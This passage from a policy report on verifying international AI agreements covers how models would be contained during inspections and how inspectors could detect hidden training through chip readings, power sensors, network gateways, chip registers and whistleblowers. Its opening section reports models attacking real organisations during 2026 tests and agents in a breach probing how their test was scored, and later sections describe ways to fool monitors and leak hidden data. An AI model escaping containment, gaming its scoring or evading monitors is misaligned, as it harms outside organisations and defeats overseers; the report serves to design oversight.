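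### Containing the model during a test

The protected test is designed to prevent theft of the model or the questions. It must also stop the model from attacking real organisations, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did during tests in 2026. Both companies were testing their own models, which they knew well. Foreign inspectors would have less experience with a model, and they would often want the version without safeguards because it gives the best evidence of what the model can do. If that version escaped, the inspection could cause the kind of harm the agreement was supposed to prevent.

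Confidential computing can make a model's escape harder to notice, because the encryption that hides the model from spies also hides it from the people running the site. *AI Security Priorities* lists two related obstacles to wider use: too few monitoring tools that respect the technology's privacy limits, and uncertainty about how to respond to an incident without looking inside the protected machine.

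Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could help, because if a model altered its weights or the test software, the hashes would no longer match and the machine would stop. But the attestation process they describe measures software as it loads, so the machine would have to keep measuring it to detect later changes. A model could also attack another computer through a permitted network connection without changing the measured software.

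The safest arrangement is an air gap, meaning the site has no connection to outside networks. Staff would bring in encrypted files and deliver the keys separately. To test a model's hacking ability, evaluators would build a copy of a company's network inside the site. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme can't verify work that uses the internet, because the model could send or receive hidden information. Tests of AI agents would therefore need copies of websites and online services.

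A simulated internet is less realistic, so a model may be more likely to recognise that it is being tested. This matters most for rules about behaviour. To check those, evaluators might need to supplement the isolated test with records of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

The agents in the Hugging Face breach apparently tried to learn how their test was scored. Because other models may do the same, the site should keep the scoring program and the correct answers on a separate machine. The model's answers could reach that machine through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. The site should also store its logs where the model can't change them, to avoid the doubts that investigators had about the agents' message board.

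Someone must also be able to stop the test quickly. In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, only the party that starts the protected machine can turn it off. At a neutral site, both sides and the host country should be able to do so, since any of them might be the first to notice an attack. A developer could misuse this power to end a test that was going badly, so the agreement should treat an interrupted test as incomplete and keep the model off the market until the evaluators have repeated the test.

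## Could inspectors tell what a declared data centre is computing?

A protected test covers only the model a developer submits. Some safety standards would restrict training itself, for example by requiring a developer to notify other governments before any training run of more than 10^26 operations. Inspectors can't enforce such a rule by testing released models, because a model's weights don't show how many operations were used to train it, and a developer may never release the model. Inspectors would need evidence of what the chips did during training.

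Inspectors would start with declared data centres, whose locations and chips the operator has reported. Finding undeclared sites is a separate problem. If an operator declares that all 100,000 chips at a site are running inference for customers, inspectors have to check that none are training an undeclared model. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation, but could do so after five years of serious effort. In 2026, researchers detected hidden training on single chips and small servers, but methods for whole data centres remained at the design or simulation stage.

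### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- network taps, which intercept the data that chips exchange
- sensors outside the chips, such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

Each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, but using several is safer because any one of them can fail. If a hidden training run had a 30% chance of escaping one layer and a 20% chance of escaping another, and the layers failed for unrelated reasons, it would have a 6% chance of escaping both. But if both layers depended on secret keys from the same chip manufacturer, someone who stole the keys could defeat both. Separate layers also help when rivals trust different things. China might doubt a feature inside an American chip but accept a power meter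 that its own engineers had examined.

Baker and colleagues expected that the layers based on chips, taps and sensors could still be circumvented until research had progressed substantially. The layers that rely on people need little new technology, but it is hard to predict how well they would work.

Inspectors could combine these layers with visits and re-running part of the declared work. The table compares the methods that apply to a declared site.

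| Method | What it observes | What a verifier can infer | Who must trust it | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Power, memory use, temperature; sometimes which program ran | Whether a chip is training | The verifier must trust the chip and the path its readings take | Readings available now, but operators could forge them |
| Sensors outside chips | Electric current or power | Whether work looks like training, or unlike the declared work | Both sides must accept the sensor | Tested on single chips; simulated for whole sites |
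| Network recording | Data entering and leaving the site | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Each side can rely on its own components | Designed, with a software simulation |
| Re-running declared work | Saved code, data and weights | Whether the declared work ran as described | Both sides must trust the computers that repeat it | Possible in part, with unsolved problems |
| Inspectors on site | Chips, cables, seals and cameras | Whether the equipment is complete and undisturbed | The operator must trust the inspectors with what they see | Needs no new technology |

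### Readings from the chips themselves

AI chips already measure their own power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. These readings should differ between training and inference. In inference, a model processes text in a "forward pass". Training adds a "backward pass", which calculates how each weight should change and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference to process the same amount of text.

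Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a program could learn to distinguish AI training from other work on a chip. They took nine readings a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. The runs included training, inference and unrelated work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The program correctly judged whether a chip was training 98.2% of the time, and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training.

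Over five rounds, the researchers invented ways to disguise training and then retrained the classifier to recognise them. It learned to catch every disguise it was trained on. It caught between 43% and 87% of training hidden by the hardest new disguises, which exploited knowledge of how an earlier version worked. Disguised training was easier to detect when it was spread over several chips, with at least 99.6% caught, partly because chips that train together exchange data in distinctive patterns. That is encouraging because frontier training uses thousands of chips, but the largest servers in the experiment had eight.

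The operator's software normally reads these measurements, so a dishonest operator could send inspectors a recording of an earlier, permitted task. Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if the hardware prevents this. The chip would need a tamper-resistant way to report its readings, a secret key to sign them, and protection against anyone replacing the monitoring software. Rahman and Tajdari leave building such hardware as an open problem.

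### Why put the devices outside the chip?

New chip features would be hard to introduce, according to Harack and colleagues. Nvidia, Huawei and other leading manufacturers might have to take part. A rival government also couldn't confirm that a new feature had no secret purpose, since a complete inspection would destroy the chip. Even if both governments accepted the design, the new chips would take several years to make up a meaningful share of those in use.

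A device outside the chip can be simpler. Both sides could inspect it or build it together in an older type of chip factory, then attach it to existing equipment. Harack and colleagues thought engineers might design, build and install them in as little as several months. The researchers would still use confidential computing on chips that already have it, partly so that an agreement wouldn't depend on a single technology.

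Their five-year assessment covers the whole verification system and is based on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers would be able to train a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms might quickly reduce the compute needed for a given ability. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work too. A system that could handle these conditions should also work in easier ones. They were optimistic about politics, however, in assuming that governments would make a serious effort. Harack and colleagues expect AI computation to remain largely unverifiable if governments lack the political will to install the equipment.

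### Measuring the current to a chip

Inspectors could put their own sensor on a chip's power cable, so the operator's software couldn't alter its readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the cables of one Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't encountered.

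They made another 680 recordings of training under four disguises, then tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the disguised training for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the hardest one. They then added a rule to detect the brief drop in power when a model updates its weights, which raised detection to at least 98%. They developed the rule to counter that disguise, so it may not work as well against new ones.

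Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier and Rahman and Tajdari's both did very well on ordinary work, but could miss about half the training under the worst unfamiliar disguise. The probe makes forgery harder, but someone has to install and guard it. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. To keep its original pace, a cheating developer would need roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips, which would make the project more expensive and perhaps easier to notice.

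### An alarm for undeclared work

A classifier that learns to recognise AI training may miss training that is disguised in a new way. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead used a monitor trained only on the declared work, which flagged anything different and so needed no examples of cheating.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200 GPU running a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. The monitor scored overlapping five-second stretches of the recording by how unusual they were, and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive scores exceeded a threshold.

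On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 periods of training, lasting from about five seconds to four minutes, within declared inference. The recording cut four of them short, and the monitor detected all of the other 188. An alarm was already active when 47 of those began. For the remaining 141, the median delay before detection was 3.0 seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work.

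The monitor depends on a calibration recording that contains only declared work. It sets its alarm threshold at the level that 5% of the stretches in that recording exceed. If an operator secretly trains a model during calibration, the training raises the threshold. When Kimpson added 18 stretches of training to 340 stretches of declared work, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden training. It raised no extra alarms on declared work, so inspectors would have had no sign that it had failed.

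An honest mistake can have the same effect. In another trial, the calibration recording included idle time, but the recordings used to train the monitor did not. The monitor missed all 188 periods of AI training without raising an alarm. Leaving idle time out of both sets caused a more obvious failure, with an alarm active for 99.97% of the chip's idle time.

Inspectors could check the monitor by running known training to see whether it raises an alarm. This would have exposed the honest mistake, because that monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. But the monitor with the corrupted calibration recording still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training while missing disguised training, so inspectors would need to test with both. They would also have to ensure that the operator couldn't train anything during the reference recordings, and spread those recordings over several days.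 In a rough check, a monitor using a reference from one day flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

An alarm from this monitor indicates undeclared work, which may not be training. The alarm was on 99.8% of the time when the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI. A company that serves many models would have to include every kind of declared work in the reference, and Kimpson didn't test how well the method works with such variety.

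### One meter for a whole site

A meter on a building's power supply would be much easier to install than 100,000 probes. It could detect training because the chips calculate together, then use less power while they exchange results. This makes the site's power draw rise and fall, usually about once a second.

The rhythm that AI training creates in a data centre's power use drifts when a chip overheats or part of the network slows down. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tracked it with a sonar technique for finding signals whose frequency changes gradually. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five-minute recordings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of such recordings, but over a whole day the method caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way, with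 a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small training experiments, the disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result.

The readings did not come from a real data centre, and the simulated training run accounted for 90% of the AI equipment's peak power. A smaller run hidden among a lot of inference would probably be harder to find. Other equipment with a similar rhythm of power use could also set off false alarms.

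Power readings are less useful for measuring how much computing took place, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham showed in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). An operation's energy cost depends on the chip's voltage, the number format and the data. An operator can do the declared work more cheaply than inspectors expect and spend the energy it saves on hidden work. Ignoring the limited time available on the chip, the largest number of hidden operations is

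*H* = [(*r*_high − *r*_low) × *D* + Δ*E*] / *r*_hidden

Here *D* is the number of declared operations, and *r*_high and *r*_low are the most and least energy each could plausibly use. Δ*E* is the uncertainty about the energy used for other purposes, such as cooling, and *r*_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could use. Suppose an operator declares 100 operations that might each use between 1.0 and 1.2 units of energy. The declared work could then use anywhere from 100 to 120 units, a range of 20. If a hidden operation uses 0.5 units, the operator could hide 40 of them within that range, even if Δ*E* is zero.

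For Nvidia's older A100 chip, the researchers calculated that power readings alone couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work. That is a cautious upper limit, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy use could hide at least 41%. Under the tightest restrictions they considered, which included re-running the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9%. If the same percentage applied to a site of 100,000 chips, hidden work equal to the capacity of up to 5,900 chips could still go undetected.

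### Re-running a sample of the declared work

Inspectors could check a declared training run by re-running a sample of it. The operator would save the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the code and training data, and make cryptographic commitments to them. Inspectors would then choose an interval at random. A trusted group of chips would start from the weights saved at the beginning of that interval, repeat the declared steps and compare the result with the next saved weights. A match would be evidence that the declared work ran as described. The operator could keep the material secret by having the check done at a neutral data centre.

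Baker and colleagues identify several unsolved problems. An operator might write code or choose data to fool the check, so researchers need tests for this. Both sides also need to secure the computers that repeat the work. The repeated results may not match the originals exactly, because chips can add numbers in different orders and round them differently. If inspectors accept small differences, an operator could use them to hide information.

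Re-running declared work can expose a false declaration, but it doesn't reveal work that the operator left out. To detect omitted work, inspectors have to compare the total computation declared with other evidence, such as the site's energy use or network traffic.

### Recording what enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for a gateway that would record all data entering and leaving a data centre. The gateway is meant to stop an operator from secretly removing the results of undeclared work, such as the weights of a new model.

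Every cable between the chips and the outside world would pass through one of these gateways. The gateway would first remove places where an operator could hide a message. Network packets, the small units in which data travels, contain some values the sender can choose freely. The gateway would replace these with random numbers that both sides help generate, so neither controls them. It would also release packets on a fixed schedule, because their timing could carry a signal.

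The gateway would then hash the contents and send only the hashes to the verifier. Passive optical splitters, which copy a light signal without processing it, would let each side check what the other's equipment was sending, so neither would have to trust a processor it didn't control. The operator would store the original data, and the verifier could later choose records to re-run at a secure site.

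The verifier wouldn't have to check every record. If a fraction *p* of the records are false, the chance of finding at least one in *k* random checks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With one false record in every thousand, 3,200 checks would find at least one about 96% of the time. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how much traffic the site handles.

The most serious remaining leak is through the model's answers. Even after checks that re-run the computation, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator might hide about 0.1 bits in each token. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that would be 40 million bits a second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes the operator controls all the outputs. Making inference repeat exactly would reduce the leak, and they note that some software can already do this on the same hardware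 under fixed conditions.

The design doesn't prevent hidden computing inside the site, and even a small leak would be enough to get a short result out. The gateway also works only if the site has no other connection, such as a concealed radio. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. They argue that existing network equipment shows the higher speed is achievable, but they have not yet tested the design in hardware.

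### What inspectors on site could add

Inspectors can't tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. But they can count chips, trace the cables, and check that no equipment bypasses a sensor or gateway. They would also need to be present when the operator makes reference recordings. The other methods therefore depend on inspectors or continuous physical monitoring of the site.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections (which the verifier can demand when it has doubts), and five include tamper-proof cameras. Only three include re-running declared work.

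If monitoring leaves doubts about some chips, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that the operator switch them off while inspectors verify that they stay off. As a last resort, the operator would shut down the whole site. Checking that a chip is off is easier than determining what a running chip is doing. But their analysis covers only technical feasibility, and a government would be reluctant to shut down a valuable data centre because of an ambiguous reading.

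### 11,000 alarms an hour

False alarms become a serious problem on a large site. Kimpson's monitor raised one in 8.8 hours on one chip. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,000 false alarms an hour.

If an inspector needed ten minutes to investigate each one, the site would need more than 1,800 inspectors on duty at all times.

This estimate extrapolates from a single alarm on one chip. If alarms occur independently, the data are consistent with anything from about 300 to 63,000 alarms an hour across the site. The alarm came during 8.35 hours of idle time, and the test included less than half an hour of inference. No alarms occurred during inference, but with so little data, the true rate could be as high as 6.3 an hour per chip, or 630,000 an hour across a busy site. Alarms also might not be independent, since a software update could set off thousands at once.

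Inspectors could reduce the number of false alarms by monitoring a random sample of chips. At the original rate, a sample of 1,000 chips would produce about 114 false alarms an hour. If a hidden training run used 1,000 of the site's 100,000 chips, the sample would include about ten of them on average, and the chance of missing them all would be less than one in 20,000. The operator must not know which chips are in the sample, or it could train on the others. Inspectors might therefore have to install sensors on every chip and secretly choose which sensors to read.

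Watching for longer would also help, because a large training run lasts for days or months. At the original rate, about 107 of the 1,000 sampled chips would have at least one false alarm in any given hour. Only about one would have a false alarm in each of three consecutive hours, if alarms in different hours were unrelated. But a chip with an unusual idle pattern might cause repeated false alarms. An operator could also keep moving the training between chips, though this would make the training less efficient.

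Inspectors could investigate an alarm only when a second check also flags the work. If that check wrongly flagged 3% of permitted work, like Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, and the two checks made unrelated mistakes, 11,000 alarms would fall to about 340. The real reduction would probably be smaller, since both checks rely partly on power use. Requiring both to agree also makes cheating easier, because the operator has to fool only one of them.

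It would be safer to use the second check to decide which alarms to investigate first. Alarms on many connected chips at once would take priority, since large training runs need many chips. For most other alarms, a computer could re-run part of the declared work and compare energy use and network records. Inspectors could then visit only when the operator's records didn't explain the alarm.

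## Could undeclared chips and hidden training be found?

A state could pass every inspection at its declared data centres while training a forbidden model at a site it never declared. This is called the completeness problem, and to solve it governments would need evidence from outside the declared sites, such as chip sales, electricity use or reports from staff.

### A hidden site of 10,000 chips

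Suppose a state secretly installs 10,000 chips that can each do about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. If each chip draws 1.5 kW, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site needs 15 MW. Chips are rarely fully busy during training, so assume the run uses 40% of their capacity:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second.

At that rate, the site would reach 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, in about 29 days. It would reach California's threshold of 10^26 in about 290 days. These figures assume fast connections between all the chips and no long breakdowns, and they leave out the computing time a real project would need for experiments and failed runs. Newer chips would shorten the schedule.

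The hidden site would be small by current standards. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimated in September 2026 that the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had a capacity of about 946 MW, 63 times the power the hidden site would use.

The table gives rough judgements, not measured detection limits, of what each source of evidence could reveal.

| Evidence | What it could plausibly reveal | How a hidden site could escape |
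|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Thousands of missing chips, but not where they went | Unrecorded production, false buyers |
| Audits of a chip register | False entries, if they make up a large enough share | Chips that nobody registered |
| Location checks | A single chip in the wrong country | Disconnecting the chip or stealing its secret key |
| Satellite images | Sites of about 100 MW or more; smaller ones mainly after a tip | Using an existing building |
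| Electricity records | Sites of about 10 MW or more | Private generators, or a factory's power supply |
| Intelligence | Any size, though large projects are more exposed | Strict secrecy |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Projects involving dozens of people or more | A small, loyal staff |

A site that uses hundreds of megawatts needs large electrical equipment, extensive cooling and months of construction, which satellites can photograph. A 15 MW site, however, could fit inside an existing factory or warehouse. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger evidence.

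Electricity records could narrow the search, but many ordinary factories use 15 MW, and the suspected government may control the power company. The records are more useful alongside chip counts. If a data centre drew 15 MW but reported only 2,000 chips, which would use about 3 MW, inspectors could ask what was using the other 12 MW. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose both their chip imports and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

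### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced chips, so the chip supply chain is easier to monitor than every place a data centre could be hidden. Inspectors would locate the chips once, ideally as they left the factory, and then keep track of them. The number missing would be the number made or imported, minus those exported, destroyed or found.

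Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment containing only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The gap is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that anyone smuggled the chips to China.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It used two methods. The first adjusted the total of publicly alleged diversions, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, for false allegations and undetected cases, and gave a median of about 530,000. The second estimated how many sellers operated in China's grey market and how much each sold, and gave a median of about 700,000.

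The rough agreement is encouraging, but nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that between 10% and 80% of it is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Trade statistics provide another check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference. Selling these chips isn't illegal in China, so Chinese importers had little reason to hide them from their own customs officers. But if China had agreed to limit its chips and wanted to cheat, it could falsify the import figures.

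These methods can reveal large flows, but a single hidden site is much smaller than their margin of error. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling is about 3% of the world's AI compute, which implies a global stock of roughly 22 million H100-equivalents. The hidden site would have about 0.05% of that, so a 1% error in the global count could hide 22 such sites.

### Auditing a chip register

A register could list each advanced chip's serial number, owner and location. Inspectors couldn't visit millions of chips, but they could check a random sample. If a share *f* of the entries is false, *n* random checks find at least one false entry with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If 1% of entries were false, 300 checks would have about a 95% chance of finding one. But a dangerous number of chips can be a tiny share of a large register. If 10,000 of 10 million registered chips were missing from their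 listed locations, only 0.1% of the entries would be false, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

The formula works only if inspectors can recognise a false entry. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with sending servers to China through a company in South-East Asia. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that they set up thousands of non-working replicas in warehouses to pass an audit by the manufacturer, Supermicro. Two people allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto some of the replicas before a government inspection. A broker has pleaded guilty, while Supermicro's co-founder denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware.

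Inspectors should check that each sampled chip works, for example by having it sign a random number with a secret key built into it. They should also visit several sites at once, so that an operator can't move the same chips from one inspection to the next.

The case also shows that detection can come late. Prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At the average price implied by Epoch AI's figures for the whole scheme, those servers would hold about 16,000 chips. The indictment became public about ten months later. Even if the chips were only as fast as H100s, someone who quickly installed 10,000 of them could have finished a training run of 10^26 operations by then.

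Inspectors who sample chips from a register can't find chips that nobody registered. To find those, they would have to compare the register with factory output, which requires access to the factories. China makes some of its own AI chips, which American sales records don't cover. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, uses these chips and has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

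As China makes more of its own chips, records kept by foreign companies will cover less of its computing power. An agreement could put inspectors in Chinese chip factories or have them count the specialised memory that AI chips need, but neither would work without China's cooperation.

### Checking where a chip is

A chip can help prove its location by replying quickly to a message from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a message from a server in Singapore to a chip in Guangzhou, roughly 2,600 km away, would take at least about 26 milliseconds to get there and back. An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster.

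A remote location check fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because another machine in Singapore could then respond in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem with such checks.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the most widely used system of this kind described so far. Customers install a program that reports on their chips to an Nvidia cloud service. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) describes an earlier version of Nvidia's technology that estimated a chip's country from signal delays. The current tool can also cryptographically confirm the identity of chips from the two newest generations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It can't do this for chips from the H100's generation, which accounted for much of the earlier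 smuggling.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool at "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved more than four times that many chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

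Nvidia hasn't said what will happen to customers that refuse to use its monitoring software. Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software can't switch off a chip. Smugglers have no reason to install it. Missing reports would therefore be useful mainly if a register listed which chips should be reporting.

American law may soon go further. The Chip Security Act passed a House committee 42 to 0 in March, in a version that did not force companies to add tracking technology or remote shut-off, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, which Congress had not yet passed. The bill would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, according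 to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

### Chips rented from another country

A chip can be at its registered location while a foreign company uses it over the internet. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, addressed this in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

The rule requires suppliers to have a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it processes. The Vanguard USA puts this at about 750 H100s. Under the assumptions used for the hidden site, 750 H100s would take more than a year to reach 10^25 operations,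 so the licence requirement would apply to a large rented cluster well before it could complete such a run.

BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a pool of chips between buildings. Suppliers must ask data centres how they check their customers, including who owns or controls them. If a data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the restricted use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

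BIS also extended its license requirement to cover shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions. American-headquartered recipients in all of these countries except the Emirates are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

These duties could produce something close to a register of large foreign users. But a customer might use shell companies to rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated providers, none of which would see the total. The rule is also an American export control, so it gives other governments no right to inspect the records. It does not help monitor data centres in the United States or Chinese chips in China.

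### People who know about the project

Even a well-hidden site needs people to buy the chips, install them and run the training. If each of 100 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting the project within a year, the chance of at least one report would be 63%. With ten people, it would be about 10%. A government could reduce the chance of a report by choosing loyal staff and telling most of them little about the project. Baker and colleagues think whether whistleblower programmes succeed depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

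*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill that the Senate passed in May 2026, which would give people who report chip smuggling 10% to 30% of the fines collected. The bill would also protect them from retaliation by their employers. This might persuade an employee of a logistics company to report false shipping papers. It would be less likely to persuade an engineer on a secret government project, who could face prison and might be unable to leave the country. An international programme would need a safe way to receive reports and somewhere for whistleblowers to live.

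Inspectors could also interview staff at declared sites and chip factories. They might ask several technicians separately where a shipment went, then compare the answers with the delivery records. This could expose a poorly prepared cover story, but Baker and colleagues note that the success of interviews depends on how well accomplices can lie. Better lie detection might help, though governments could abuse it.

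Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit informants and break into computer networks to search for sites that inspectors have no right to visit. But an agency may refuse to reveal its sources, which makes its claims hard for other countries to check. An agreement could let a government use intelligence to request an inspection without treating that intelligence as proof of a violation.

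### Compute thresholds go out of date

A search for hidden training needs some idea of how large a dangerous training run would be. That size falls as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If training efficiency improves threefold each year, a model that took 10^26 operations will take

10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24

operations after three years. The hidden site could complete this in about 11 days. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the model will take about 4.6 × 10^23 operations, or roughly 32 hours at the site.

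Both rates are illustrative, but at either one a fixed threshold would soon be too high. Governments could lower the threshold every year, but that would bring more companies and universities under the rule and require inspectors to look for smaller sites. They could instead base the rule on what models can do, but inspectors can't test a model they don't know exists.

Scher and Thiergart say the size of a model's main training run is only sometimes a useful proxy for risk. They add that future agreements may also need to cover inference and later training. Both can give a model new abilities without another main training run large enough to cross the threshold.

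### Distributed training and open weights

Developers can also divide a training run between several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run, and that a ban would encourage cheaters to try this. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each would draw only 1.5 MW per site, making them much harder to find from satellite images or electricity records. But the state would still need 10,000 chips, and probably more, because communication over long distances usually makes training less efficient. More sites also mean more deliveries and more people who might talk, so spreading out the chips does little to prevent detection through chip records or whistleblowers.

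A cheater might also use declared sites that are too small to attract inspections. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between small groups of chips, perhaps 128 each, so that each group can send out text but can't efficiently exchange training updates with the others. If each chip produced 2,000 tokens a second, a group would need to send only about 5 million bits a second. At that speed, a full update for a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, would take about 37 days to send. Developers can compress updates and send them less often, so inspectors would have to keep testing whether the limit was tight enough.

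Openly released weights are a harder problem because they let a cheater skip most of the training. Suppose a published model took 10^25 operations to train, and giving it a dangerous ability took another 1% of that. A group with 100 H100s could do the extra training in about 29 days. The chips would draw about 150 kW, which would be very hard to notice from outside the building.

Chip tracking would do little to stop such a project. An agreement could instead require developers to test models before publishing the weights, including tests of what the models can do after further training.

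### Would the most capable models still need large clusters?

Frontier developers can also use more efficient methods, and if they apply them on much larger clusters, a hidden project may remain well behind the best declared models. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the largest developers are likely to keep expanding. In that case, chip tracking could still help governments detect an attempt to overtake the frontier, even if it missed smaller projects.

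This is less reassuring if the danger comes from a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A hidden project doesn't need the world's best model for that, so staying behind the frontier would only delay it.

An agreement that stopped declared developers from training larger models would also let hidden projects catch up. With the same kind of chips, the 15 MW site has about 1/63 of the computing power of a 946 MW site. If training efficiency improved threefold each year, the hidden site could match what the larger one can do today in about 3.8 years. At a sixfold rate, it would take about 2.3 years. Slowing the publication of more efficient training methods might delay this, but the hidden project's own researchers could keep improving their methods.

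## What do nuclear, chemical, biological and export-control regimes show?

Arms inspectors have dealt with hidden sites and incomplete declarations for decades, with mixed results. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspected Iraq every year without detecting its nuclear weapons programme, while American and Russian inspectors counted each other's missiles for years with few serious disputes. An AI agreement would probably borrow from these inspection regimes, but some of their methods depend on physical properties that AI models don't have.

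### How nuclear accounting works

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) considers the bargain in the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model for AI. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. The IAEA checks the first promise through safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection for nuclear material.

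The operator of a nuclear plant lists all the material on site, including its type, quantity, form and location. After each accounting period, the IAEA calculates

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The answer should be close to zero, allowing for measurement errors. Inspectors analyse samples to check the operator's figures. They also put seals and cameras on stored material so they don't have to remeasure all of it on each visit. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 sensors and 23,000 seals, according to figures quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty.

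Inspectors also need to know how much missing material would matter. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components, which helps it decide how often to inspect. The estimates range from 7–10 days for plutonium metal to 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium. They assume the state has already built and tested the equipment.

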